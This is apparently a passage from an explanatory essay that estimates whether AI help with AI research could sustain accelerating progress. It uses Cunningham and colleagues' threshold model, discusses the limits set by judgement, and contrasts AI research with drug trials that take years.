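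None of these measurements shows how much pooling contributed. That would require comparing copies that learn from one another with otherwise identical copies that don't, and the companies have published no such comparison for their own research. Anthropic released several better models between February and August, and its staff presumably got better at using them. Either change could have produced most of the rise from 1% to 26%.

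### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Better AI systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, work out how strong this feedback loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or human staff.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate from past data that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. They also estimate that each 1% improvement has made the next one harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes about 1% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

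To see how close AI companies are to the threshold of 15% per point, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If METR's figures of 1.4 to 2 times are closer to the truth and built up over the same 16 points, the gain is 2–4% per point. To reach 15%, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over that period.

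However, the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and research effort has too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for efficiency. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year as a result, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold rises.

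The average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

Their analysis treats judgement mainly as something that could hold the loop back. They name "lack of taste" as one reason AI systems might help with only some parts of research, in which case a shortage of human researchers would limit the rest. They leave a proper model of judgement for future work, but they do analyse what happens when AI systems improve only some of the algorithms a company needs. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the improvement would at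 most halve the total the company needs.

AI will probably help most where a company can cheaply check whether a change worked, such as making a finished model run faster. It will probably help less with questions such as which network design to develop, where checking is expensive. Judgement matters most on those questions, so a burst of progress could easily end when it reaches them. Pooling experience would prolong the burst if it gave copies the judgement to continue, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

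### When each experiment takes years

In AI research, an experiment may take hours, and a better result can improve the AI system doing the research. Neither is true of most physical research. Suppose a drug company starts human trials of ten drugs a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success takes eight years from first trial to approval. These round numbers are roughly typical of the industry.

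With perfect judgement about which drugs to test, the company would get ten approvals a year instead of one. Better selection could therefore increase output more here than in the example where one experiment in five is useful, and because trials are so expensive, choosing well is worth a great deal. But the first extra approval would come eight years after the first better choice. More copies could shorten the paperwork and the analysis, but it would take as long as before to find out whether patients got better.

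The judgement would also improve slowly, because a pool of copies that learned from the company's own trials would see only ten results a year. If the pool waited for the results of one set of choices before making the next, it would complete two rounds in 16 years. Copies that learned from day-long training runs would complete more than 5,800 rounds in the same time. Early signs, such as a change in a patient's blood, could shorten the wait if they reliably predicted whether the drug would work.

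Old records could be more useful in drug development than in AI research. Human biology stays the same while AI methods go out of date, so a trial that failed 20 years ago may still help predict which drugs will fail now. Many such results are unpublished and held by separate companies. If the companies agreed to share them, a model could start with far more cases than any one company has, without waiting for new trials.

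Better drugs also don't improve the next generation of drug researchers, so drug development mostly lacks the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. They think AI progress could accelerate in areas where a computer can check the answers, while messier fields improve slowly. Drug development would still benefit if general advances in AI carried over to it.
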